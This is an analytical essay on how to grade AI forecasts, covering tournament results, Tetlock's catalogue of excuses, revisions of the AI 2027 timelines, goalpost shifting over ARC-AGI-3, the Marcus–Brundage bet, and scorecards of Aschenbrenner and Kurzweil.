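Superforecasters shared a mistake about AI. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and domain experts on 172 questions, with dates from a few years ahead to 2100 and beyond. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to AI achievements that later occurred.

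| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU benchmark | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY benchmark | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each row favours the experts by a factor of 2.2 to 3.7. Any one of these modest questions therefore separates the groups more than two years without AGI separates the forecasters in the first example. Multiplying the four factors gives about 65, but that overstates the evidence because the four misses aren't independent.

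Over all 38 questions the groups were about equally accurate. Both greatly overestimated progress in green technology. For example, the experts' median forecast for carbon captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.6 million tonnes, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

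The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk. The most and least accurate participants held much the same range of views about 2100, so accuracy about 2025 gave a grader little help in deciding whether to trust the worried or the unworried about the long run.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he hasn't, then after eight years the likelihood ratio in favour of the superforecasters will be $0.99/0.91$, or less than 1.1.

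## Revised forecasts and shifted standards

Forecasters can change an open forecast until its deadline, and good ones do so often because new evidence keeps arriving. A post headed "update" can contain both genuine updates, such as lowering a probability from 60% to 20%, and goalpost shifting, such as keeping the probability at 60% and deciding that "AGI" meant something easier all along.

Take a forecaster who gives AGI by the end of 2027 a 60% chance for two years and 20% for the final year. AGI doesn't arrive. Forecasting tournaments commonly score each day's forecast and average the results, which here gives a Brier score of

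$$\frac{24\times0.36+12\times0.04}{36}\approx0.25.$$

The correction improved the score, since staying at 60% throughout would have given 0.36, but the two years of overconfidence still count. A grader who looked only at the last figure would give 0.04. A forecaster who stayed at 60% and persuaded the grader that a good coding agent counts as AGI would score 0.16, better than the forecaster who admitted the mistake.

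### What experts say after a miss

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how experts react when their forecasts fail. Beginning in the 1980s, he collected about 28,000 forecasts for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Most questions were about whether something would stay the same, increase or decrease. The experts barely beat chance and were less accurate than simple rules that extrapolated recent trends. "Hedgehogs", who explain most things by one big idea, did worse than "foxes", who draw on many.

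For some questions Tetlock also asked, before anyone knew the outcome, how likely each outcome would be if the expert's own view of the underlying forces was right, and how likely if the main rival view was. The answers commit the expert to an update. Someone who is 80% sure of their own view, and who gives an outcome 20% on that view and 60% on the rival one, should be only

$$\frac{0.8\times0.2}{0.8\times0.2+0.2\times0.6}\approx57\%$$

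sure once that outcome has occurred. Experts whose forecasts failed usually moved much less than their own numbers required.

Tetlock had already catalogued their reasons in *Theory-Driven Reasoning About Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (1999):

- They were wrong only on timing, and the event will still come.
- It almost happened. Experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power could point to the coup of August 1991, and those who had expected Canada to break up could point to Quebec's referendum of 1995, which failed by about one percentage point.
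- An outside shock intervened.
- It was the right mistake to make, because overestimating the Soviet Union was safer than underestimating it.
- The conditions for the forecast never held.
- Politics is too unpredictable for anyone to judge a forecaster by it.
- The forecast was sound, and an unlikely outcome happened to come up.

Any of these defences can be true. In the book, Tetlock recalculated the scores with credit for near misses and for errors in the direction an expert considered safer. This narrowed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes but didn't close it. He was more suspicious of how selectively experts used the defences, since those who had been right seldom volunteered that they had almost been wrong.

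Several of the defences have counterparts in the AI debate, though most were offered before the forecast's deadline had passed. The closest to "wrong only on timing" is Kokotajlo's comment of November 2025, quoted in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, that things "seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". He also gave a new date, "around 2030", and so risked being wrong again, and the team later quantified the delay with a pace multiplier. In the same post, the team denies ever having been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. If 2027 passes without AGI, that denial would amount to saying that a less likely date had failed to come up. This would be fair, because the team published its uncertainty along with the scenario.

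The team also argues that AGI might come soon "and thus we should be prepared". This resembles the "right mistake" defence, but it is a reason to plan for an early date and doesn't make a wrong date correct. Narayanan and Kapoor's remark that AI's social effects in three to five years are "anyone's guess" resembles the claim that the future is too unpredictable, but they made it in advance and applied it to everyone.

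There are fewer examples so far of the "it almost happened" and outside-shock defenses, because the main deadlines haven't passed. If 2027 ends without an intelligence explosion, the training pauses of 2026 would be an obvious shock to cite. The team has already made its forecasts conditional on there being no deliberate slowdown, so a grader should ask whether the pauses count as one rather than treat the appeal as a new excuse.

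### How the medians moved

The *AI 2027* forecasters have published enough of their past forecasts for a grader to check how they revise them. The table gives their median dates for strong AGI. Larsen's dates come from Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, and the last row applies the shift of about a year and a half announced in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

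| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Larsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | No figure |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | No figure |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | No figure |

Within seven months of publication, all three forecasts had moved two to four years later. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved back towards earlier dates. In the same update, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo's "2028" of April 2025 and "mid-2028" of April 2026 refer to different milestones, so they don't show that he returned to his original forecast. The earlier figure is for AI that matches top experts at almost everything, and the later one is for an automated coder,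 meaning AI that a company would rather keep than its software engineers.

A forecaster's median date for AGI can move later without a change of view. If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in any given year, the median is always about 3.1 years away, because $0.8^{3.1}\approx0.5$. Each year without AGI moves the date a year later. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later and Lifland's about three and a half (counting "2028" as the middle of 2028, as the team does). Only nine months passed in that time, so most of the movement was a real change of view.

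Honest probabilities also shouldn't drift in a direction the forecaster could have predicted. In symbols,

$$E[p_{\text{later}}]=p_{\text{now}},$$

because anyone who expects to be more confident next year has a reason to be more confident today. Lifland's median for AGI was 2060 in 2021, then 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and finally 2031 in April 2025. That is five revisions in a row towards earlier dates. If each had been equally likely to go either way, a run of five in one direction would happen one time in sixteen, so the record hints that he updated too slowly but doesn't prove it.

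Lifland's notes on why he revised his forecasts are unusually frank. He writes that he forgets exactly why he moved his forecast to 2038, and he thinks he moved it to 2035 at least partly because he was spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. Those people may know something, but spending time with them is not in itself evidence about AI.

The April 2026 revision had clearer causes, mainly faster progress in coding agents. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of how long a coding task an automated coder must be able to complete, from three years of human work to one, and listed this change among his reasons. The milestone itself stayed the same, because it is defined by what a company would rather give up. If he had defined it by task length, changing three years to one would have shifted the goalposts.

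### Mode against median

In the winter of 2025–26, several newspapers reported that AI Futures Project had postponed its forecast. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". AI Futures Project complained that The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared its old mode, the single most likely year, with the output of a new model run on median settings. The articles also attributed that output to Kokotajlo, but it came from Lifland's settings, the default on the model's website.

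An invented example shows how large the error can be.

| Chance that AGI arrives | By end of 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old forecast | 8% | 22% | 20% | 12% | 8% | 30% |
| New forecast | 2% | 16% | 15% | 9% | 8% | 50% |

The mode is 2027 in both rows, but the median moves from the end of 2028 to the end of 2030, a delay of two years. A journalist who compares the old mode with the new median will report a move from 2027 to the end of 2030, which overstates the delay by more than 50%.

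The Guardian was more careful than the complaint suggests. According to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian retelling of the article, the original called 2027 a "most likely" estimate and said other team members had later dates in mind. It also quoted Kokotajlo's statement that the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication, but still compared 2027 with the early 2030s.

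Readers will naturally take 2027 as the forecast of a scenario called *AI 2027*, and the team knew when it published that the title didn't match its forecasts. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when they began the first draft in January 2024, but it had slipped to 2028 two months before the launch. Alexander subtitled *Introducing AI 2027* "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and one of his reasons for keeping the year was that it would be "annoying to change". Anyone who read that far had fair warning, but most people who have heard of the scenario know only its title. It is reasonable to criticise how the team communicates, but not to grade it as if it had expressed confidence in 2027.

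Calling 2027 the most likely year raises a subtler problem. The authors wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would probably happen next. A step can overrun by far more than it can finish early, so the most likely total time is longer than the sum of the most likely times for each step. For example, ten independent steps might each most likely take two months but take three on average. If their durations follow a common lopsided distribution (a gamma distribution with shape 3), the most likely total is 29 months, not 20. A story built from likely steps can therefore move faster than its authors' own most likely timeline without any of them noticing.

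### 2027 after all

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly. They had added two ways of estimating when coding will be automated, based on how much AI speeds up engineers and on revenue. Less than three months later, on 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) announced a much larger change. The post's full title ends "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

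The text is more guarded than the title. All the authors think that a *superhuman AI researcher* will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. "After all" suggests a return to an earlier forecast, which is partly true of Kokotajlo, whose median for AGI was 2027 until early 2025. Lifland's had never been earlier than 2031. The title again gives a year without the probability attached to it, which the authors had complained about newspapers doing ten months earlier.

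Their main evidence was a METR report on Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there and concluded that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes one of METR's main pieces of evidence, the test scores of every model Anthropic has built, including three unreleased ones. The trend line through these scores becomes about twice as steep around October 2025. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI, which matches $2^{0.8}\approx1.74$. The same conversion gives about 1.2 and 2.4 at the ends of METR's range.

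The team's treatment of their old forecast is a good example of honest updating. They report that even Kokotajlo's version of their August model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November. If the estimate of the speed-up is right, that forecast gets a logarithmic penalty of at least $-\ln0.04\approx3.2$. They concluded that the model was probably wrong, rather than that an unlikely event had occurred, and began to look for the reason, though without reaching strong conclusions. They also put the AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although in February they had found AI's effect on research to be the measure furthest behind that scenario.

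Critics disagree about whether the revision was too late or too large. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many people were correcting an earlier failure to update, since the companies had been describing their internal pace for months. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes the opposite complaint. He at first endorsed METR's findings but grew less comfortable with them. He suspects that more computing power for experiments drove much of the acceleration. He also points out that METR studied the automation of AI research and did not address whether automated research leads to superintelligence.

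His second objection concerns how forecasters should revise their estimates. The chance of AI that beats experts before 2028 is roughly the chance that a superhuman AI researcher arrives early enough, multiplied by the chance that the rest follows in time. If METR's report raises the first chance from 20% to 60%, someone who puts the second at 50% should go from 10% to 30%, and a sceptic who puts it at 5% should go from 1% to 3%. Both respond correctly to the report by tripling their estimates, but the sceptic still has no reason to expect superintelligence soon.

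New evidence came from OpenAI as well as METR. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, OpenAI's data on its internal work show that the length of task its AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart imply. These data don't directly contradict METR, because they come from a different company and measure messier work than test scores do, but they weaken the case for applying Anthropic's acceleration to AI in general.

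An outside grader can score the old forecast now and the new one at the end of 2027, but can't yet tell whether the revision was the right size. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which its co-founder Sam McCandlish called proprietary and potentially useful to competitors. METR accepts that readers therefore have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

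### When a breakthrough doesn't count

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI's effects will be slow, not that its capabilities will improve slowly. They say a new breakthrough therefore shouldn't count against them, so they rarely revise their forecasts. A critic could fairly suspect that this protects their thesis from the most common kind of evidence.

There are two good reasons to think it states their view correctly. Their April 2025 essay was already built on the distinction between inventing methods and putting them to use, so they didn't add it after an embarrassment. They also applied the distinction when it hurt their case, by declining to count GPT-5's poor reception as support. Tetlock's experts, by contrast, tended to demand better evidence only after their forecasts had failed.

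But the exemption can't cover every breakthrough. They have accepted that strong AGI developed and deployed within a decade would refute their view or make it useless. Counted from the joint statement of November 2025, that decade ends in late 2035. They also expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. "Many" is vague, but if almost no such jobs were left in 2050, that would clearly refute this forecast.

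Narayanan and Kapoor could still use their definition of strong AGI to avoid conceding that their forecast had failed. In Asterisk, they treat strong AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, and they think nobody will develop it in a laboratory because it needs feedback from the real world. If a company announced a model in 2029 that did every remote job in its tests as well as the best employees, Narayanan and Kapoor could say that it wasn't strong AGI until firms had deployed it and it had learned on the job. That would be consistent with what they wrote, and reasonable for a year or two. If firms then dismissed most of their remote workers and the two were still discussing the definition, they would be using it to protect their forecast from refutation.

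Their concession that they are more likely wrong if recursive self-improvement "is achieved" is more useful to a grader, because it names something that could happen soon. They don't think that it will lead to superintelligence, since better technical design can't remove the external obstacles. But a concession like this requires a revision if the event occurs. For illustration, give their thesis a 90% chance of being right, and let recursive self-improvement have a 30% chance if it is right and 90% if it is wrong. Once it happens, the chance that the thesis is wrong rises from 10% to

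$$\frac{0.1\times0.9}{0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.3}=25\%.$$

They would still probably be right. By the same concession, they may become more confident if AI clearly fails to improve its successors.

The word "achieved" sets no clear threshold for self-improvement. AI has helped to build AI for years, and nobody expects the process to begin on a particular day. For its own safety rules, Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said it didn't believe its models had reached this point. The estimate of 1.7 times is just below that, but its range includes the threshold. If Narayanan and Kapoor adopted Anthropic's threshold, or any other number, they would have to revise their forecast when AI crossed it. Without one, they can always say that self-improvement has begun but not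 been achieved.

### Thresholds that move once AI reaches them

Goalpost shifting is an old accusation in arguments about AI, and the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 revived it. The ARC-AGI-3 test consists of small, unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize Foundation's standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test, and 99.9% with a harness that includes OpenAI's own features. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the test. The Next Web replied in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (September 2026). ARC Prize Foundation said that it wasn't claiming that Astra is AGI, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of such claims, disputed that it is, as Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (September 2026).

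A forecast that "AI will score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026" would be right with one harness and wrong with the other. ARC Prize Foundation treats the standard harness as the one for comparing models, so a grader should use it unless the forecaster specified otherwise. A forecaster interested in what a finished product can do might reasonably prefer the other harness, since customers buy the model together with its software. Either choice is defensible if it is made before the result is known, but a sceptic who then switches to the lower score is changing the standard, as is an enthusiast who switches to the higher one.

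Whether refusing to call Astra AGI counts as goalpost shifting depends on what each person had said earlier. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, wrote in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can make up tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that definition, solving one version of the test is never enough, and new versions are planned. Narayanan and Kapoor can also refuse without changing their standard. Ten months before Astra, they had agreed with the *AI 2027* team that AI might saturate even ARC-AGI-3 by 2027 or 2028, and added that high benchmark scores don't show that the underlying work is easy to automate. Someone who had called the test a reliable sign of general intelligence in March and a mere puzzle collection in September cannot claim the same consistency.

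With Chollet's definition, however, a grader can show that AGI hasn't arrived for as long as someone can produce a suitable task, but can never quite confirm that it has. A forecaster who wants to use the definition needs to add a time limit, for instance that a named group has tried for a year and found no such task.

### Fixing the terms with a bet

Two people who expect to disagree later can write down the threshold together. At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, published a bet on whether AI systems would be able to do at least eight of these ten things by the end of 2027:

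1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow its twists, know when to laugh, and summarise it without inventions.
2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about plot, character and motives.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious fabrications.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
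6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in plain language or by working with a non-expert.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human involvement.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays in the same way.
9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries in the same way.
10. Convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

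If AI manages eight, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it doesn't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At these odds, Brundage needs a $20/22$ chance of winning, or about 91%, to break even. Marcus could have accepted the odds while thinking he would probably lose, so they are very weak evidence of what he expected.

The bet is still open. Three of the tasks require prize-winning quality, and completing the other seven isn't enough for Brundage to win, so AI must also produce at least one book, screenplay or discovery of that standard. These three tasks are also the most loosely worded. Juries award Pulitzers and Oscars to a few works a year and disagree about them, and the word "calibre" requires judges to imagine what a jury would have done. Astra's ARC result on small puzzle games is some evidence about the video game task, though most commercial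 games are more complex. The computer-checked proofs that OpenAI released in October are some evidence about the tenth task, but a model that can formalize its own proofs may still struggle with arbitrary ones from the literature.

The bet fixes the deadline, the number of tasks and the stakes, but leaves judges to decide part of what its terms mean. It is still a large improvement on an argument about whether AI "really" understands films, because neither man can replace a task that AI has mastered with a harder one, or drop one that AI has failed. The bet binds nobody else, and Marcus could lose it and still consistently deny that the winning systems are AGI, because the bet doesn't mention AGI.

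Most forecasters will never sign a bet, but a grader can put similar demands on their revisions:

- The old forecast stays public with its date and probability, and counts in the score for as long as it stood.
- If a term has to change its meaning, the forecaster gives a probability under both meanings.
- The forecaster names the evidence and says which part of the forecast it bears on. A report about AI research should move a forecast about the whole economy only through a stated link.
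- The forecaster would have treated the opposite result as evidence in the other direction.
- Any excuse that removes a miss from the record was already in the forecast before the outcome.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* meets the first and third of these demands in a few lines. The author had expected AI to manage software engineering tasks about 4 times longer than METR's measurements suggest when the work is easy and cheap to check. The factor now seems to be about 20, and could plausibly be well over 100. The post gives both figures, calls the old one a mistake, and points readers to the earlier predictions where the mistake appears.

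## Who grades and how verdicts are added up

Four people graded Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* between June 2025 and August 2026. They relied on much of the same news, but a reader who turns their verdicts into a success rate can get anything from zero to 75%.

### Four gradings of one essay

The earliest of these assessments, an audit by Nathan Delisle, compares public data with the growth rates Aschenbrenner forecast. For *How did Leopold do?*, Harris (2026) had Anthropic's language model Claude check the main claims and Google's Gemini look for faults in two further rounds. Someone who posts as Edison wrote the two-year scorecard that marked "open source fades" as wrong. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) separates the technical forecasts from the political ones.

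| Grader | Date | Method | Claims chosen | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delisle | June 2025 | Public data against forecast growth rates | Computing power, algorithms, "unhobbling", clusters, investment, chips, revenue, electricity | Pace "roughly supported"; revenue several months behind |
| Harris | March 2026 | Analysis by Claude, checks by Gemini | Themes from the whole essay | Infrastructure ahead, benchmarks roughly met, revenue and government response behind, AGI unresolved |
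| Edison | June 2026 | One of four grades for each claim, with Claude's help | Eight | 3 on track, 1 wrong, 2 open, 2 too early |
| Dubach | May 2026, revised in August | Essay with a scorecard | Technology, infrastructure, politics, AI safety | At first 8 confirmed and 8 falsified; now no count, and a provisional verdict on politics |

All four wrote as individuals. Harris says Aschenbrenner's essay had influenced Harris's own thinking about AI timelines. Edison admits to "an obvious interest" in attracting readers to the scorecard's website. That interest is a reason to give clear verdicts, since few people would visit a scorecard with eight "open" ones, but it needn't favour or harm Aschenbrenner. Dubach writes about quantitative finance and published on his own site, where nobody else had to approve the result.

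The four gradings are also not fully independent. Edison used Delisle's and Harris's work as evidence, and cited Delisle's audit as the reason for marking the forecast about computing power "on track". Harris first saw that audit when a commenter linked to it in April, and then called it more careful.

### Turning verdicts into a percentage

Edison marks three of the eight claims "on track" and one "wrong". If "on track" counts as a success, the three successes are 75% of those four claims but 38% of all eight. However, Edison defines "on track" only as evidence consistent with the prediction's trajectory. The scheme can mark a forecast wrong before its deadline, but it has no grade for one that has come true. A strict reader would therefore count no successes in eight, which would be too harsh on Aschenbrenner because most of the deadlines lie ahead.

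Edison lists two more claims below his table without grading them. One is the revenue forecast, which was behind schedule at the time, and the other is that people would experience the new models as a shocking leap. Edison mentions both to avoid flattering Aschenbrenner, but leaving them out of the count still flatters him, because counting them as misses would lower his score from 75% to 50%.

A grader who wants one number could give each claim a probability of coming true. Suppose the three "on track" claims get 80% each, the "wrong" one 5%, the two open ones 30% and the two distant ones 20%. The expected number of successes is then

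$$3\times0.8+0.05+2\times0.3+2\times0.2=3.45.$$

These probabilities are invented, but a grader who published real ones could later get a Brier score too. Nobody can score "on track".

Dubach made a simpler first count in May 2026, writing in *Leopold Aschenbrenner: Situational Awareness Two Years On* that eight predictions about technology and infrastructure had "confirmed cleanly" and eight about politics had failed. The failures included predictions that the AI labs would merge voluntarily, that Congress would appropriate trillions, and that the democracies would form a coalition. None of these predictions was due yet. The revised page drops the count and calls the political verdict provisional, because some deadlines run to 2027–28 or the end of the decade.

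This was the right correction, though it doesn't help every political forecast equally. Aschenbrenner expected export controls to tighten, but Dubach reports that the American government loosened them, first by scrapping a rule on the spread of AI chips and then by letting Nvidia sell better chips to China in return for a 25% charge. A move in the opposite direction is stronger evidence against a forecast than the absence of a merger that still has two years to happen.

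The eight successes also varied in quality. One of the strongest was about GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science on which the leading model scored 60% when Aschenbrenner wrote. He expected models to master it within a generation or two, and by May 2026 a Google model had scored 94.3%. A much weaker success was about the chip company AMD. Aschenbrenner had cited AMD's forecast of a $400 billion market for AI accelerators in 2027. Dubach counted this as confirmed after AMD repeated it and issued a larger forecast for 2030, although repeating a forecast does not confirm it.

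### Which claims get graded

Edison acknowledges a bias towards easily graded claims, and Delisle's audit shows how far that bias can go. Delisle checked the inputs to AI progress, such as chips, money and electricity, but left open whether they would produce the capabilities Aschenbrenner expected. Readers who see only that the audit supports the forecasts could easily miss that it doesn't test the main one.

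The most important and most disputed claim in Harris's grading, about rivalry between the United States and China, was added last and only because a reader complained. Harris's first version gave the subject little space. The commenter huw objected that the essay's biggest crux was whether an arms race would develop, and said there was no sign of one. Harris agreed that the grading had underemphasised the subject and added a section on it, concluding that competition had intensified as Aschenbrenner predicted and that most of his specifics were right. Another commenter, JoshYou, saw little or no evidence that China was betting heavily on scaling up AI.

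Even a grader who picks the right claim can change it while writing it down. AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* (2025), which reports on a group of friends who read the essay together, quotes the original prediction that machines will "outpace many college graduates" by 2025/26. Edison's table records this as models outpacing college graduates "across knowledge work". The original could be true if AI beats many graduates at exams, as the newsletter's author thinks it clearly does, but Edison's version is much harder to satisfy.

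The two camps are also hard to compare when they make different numbers of claims. Suppose a race forecaster makes 40 dated claims, gives each an 80% chance, and is perfectly calibrated, so eight fail. A normal-technology forecaster makes two claims, and one fails. The race forecaster has eight times as many misses but a success rate of 80% against 50%. Neither comparison is fair, because the normal-technology forecaster may have chosen two hard questions or avoided 38 others.

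Success rates favor cautious forecasters. The software engineer Dan Luu reviewed the records of well-known futurists and a few other forecasters. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100% accuracy, but Caplan mostly took the other side of other people's bad bets and made very conservative predictions. The programmer Steve Yegge gets only 50%, but Luu found Yegge's general vision of the future quite accurate, so someone planning for a changing industry might well learn more from Yegge than from Caplan.

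A better comparison would have both camps answer the same questions. If the normal-technology forecaster would have given each of the 40 claims 50%, their Brier score is 0.25, against 0.16 for the race forecaster. If they would also have said 80%, the two scores tie, and the forecasters never disagreed about those claims. If Narayanan and Kapoor decline to give probabilities, a grader can still judge the race forecaster's calibration, but shouldn't announce a winner.

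### Whether every claim should count equally

Dubach compares Aschenbrenner's argument to a series circuit, in which one broken component stops the current. As he reconstructs it, fast growth in computing power brings AGI soon, rivalry with China then makes private labs too insecure to hold it, and the government can take over safely because researchers can solve the problem of keeping AI under control. If each of the three premises had an independent 75% chance of being true, all of them would hold with a probability of only

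$$0.75^3\approx0.42.$$

An equal count of successes hides this. Three correct forecasts about electricity can't make up for a failed premise about China.

The circuit describes Aschenbrenner's *advice* well because, as Dubach argues, a crash government programme to build AI is reckless if nobody can control the AI. It describes his *prediction* less well, because governments can do reckless things. Dubach himself notes that OpenAI's decision to dissolve its team for controlling very capable AI weakened one link, Aschenbrenner's optimism about safety, but strengthened another, his case for taking AI out of private hands.

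The right weights therefore depend on what the reader wants to know. To judge Aschenbrenner's skill as a forecaster, it makes sense to ignore how much of his argument rests on each claim and give more credit for successes few people expected. To decide whether to treat the labs' secrets as a military matter, a reader should weight each claim by how much that advice depends on it. Edison's single "Wrong" then matters more than the three "on track" verdicts, because the case for secrecy depends on the claim it applies to.

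Graders could choose the weights to get the result they want. If the open-source claim counts three times and Edison's three "on track" claims count once each, the success rate falls from 75% to 50%. If the open-source claim counts nine times, the rate falls to 25%. Graders should set the weights before they look at the evidence, and ask the forecaster which claims the conclusion doesn't need.

Dependence also matters when a forecaster gets the right result for the wrong reasons. AGI Friday asks whether Aschenbrenner would be vindicated if AI made the predicted jump by 2027 but entirely through "unhobbling", with no help from larger base models. The dated claim would be right, but his extrapolation from computing power would have failed, so readers would have less reason to trust the rest of the curve.

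### The longer record of Ray Kurzweil

The inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999, with a long list of predictions for 2009. He graded them himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010). He divided the list into 147 predictions and found 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He counted the first two groups as successes, which gave him 86%. In an earlier count, which IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reproduces, he divided the same book into 108 predictions and counted 102 successes, or 94%.

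In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) had volunteers grade the book instead. He split it into 172 statements, which they rated on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. Nine volunteers he had recruited rated 42% of the statements true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. The figures were 30% and 57% for a second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia. Luu later checked a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions, which an admirer had cited in support of the 86% figure, and found 7% of them accurate.

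| Grader | Predictions | Counted as right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, earlier count | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 | 30% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% |

The last row isn't directly comparable because it used a different list of predictions. The other rows concern one book, and Kurzweil's figures are at least twice as high as those of either group of volunteers. He blamed his critics' choice of examples, complaining that one critic had listed three accurate predictions and five false ones while ignoring over a hundred others. That may have been a fair complaint about that critic, but it can't explain Armstrong's result, because Armstrong's list included every prediction.

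Leniency explains more of Kurzweil's high score for his own predictions. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counts this as correct partly because people carry phones in their shirt pockets and wear music players as pins. He also counts some predictions as "essentially correct" because they were only a few years from coming true, arguing that he had made them for decades and not for exact years. Without the "essentially correct" group, his score falls from 86% to 78%.

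The tally also depends on how a grader divides the text into statements. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first statement false and the second true, then wondered why a trivial addition should count as a separate success. Another commenter pointed out that dividing the text can also multiply errors. If three statements depend on a fourth that turns out false, a strict grader counts four errors where Kurzweil might count one.

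Armstrong still considered Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster, because even 30% was much better than chance for such specific predictions, but thought his self-assessment was very poor. The volunteers judged his predictions for 2019 more harshly, classing 24% as true or weakly true and 67% as false or weakly false, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*.

On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky judged past futurists more kindly than Luu did, but he conceded that there is no clear quantitative benchmark for forecasting accuracy and that calling a record fine or bad is a judgment call.

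### Authors, rivals, markets and language models

Kurzweil's record shows the risk of self-grading, but authors know what they meant, and some grade themselves severely. The AI Futures Project, for example, preferred the less flattering average for *AI 2027*, and its worst number came from an estimate that outsiders could not have forced it to publish. Self-grading is most useful when authors admit a failure and least useful when they count a loose claim as a success.

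A rival grader's praise is more credible than their criticism. Narayanan and Kapoor's praise for the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay is stronger evidence than the same praise from Alexander, who later worked with Kokotajlo. Their criticism of its social predictions would need more checking if Kokotajlo had not agreed with it. If allies and rivals graded the same list of predictions, a reader could accept the verdicts they share and look closely at the rest.

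Dubach also uses financial markets to grade forecasts. Aschenbrenner runs an investment fund and has described the trades that follow from his views. Shares in chip and power companies rose, but a bet on real interest rates above 10% had not paid off by May 2026, when real rates were about 2% to 2.4%. Market prices don't depend on anyone's reading of an essay. But chip shares can rise because investors expect an AI boom, whether or not AGI follows, so the gains are weak evidence for the boldest forecasts.

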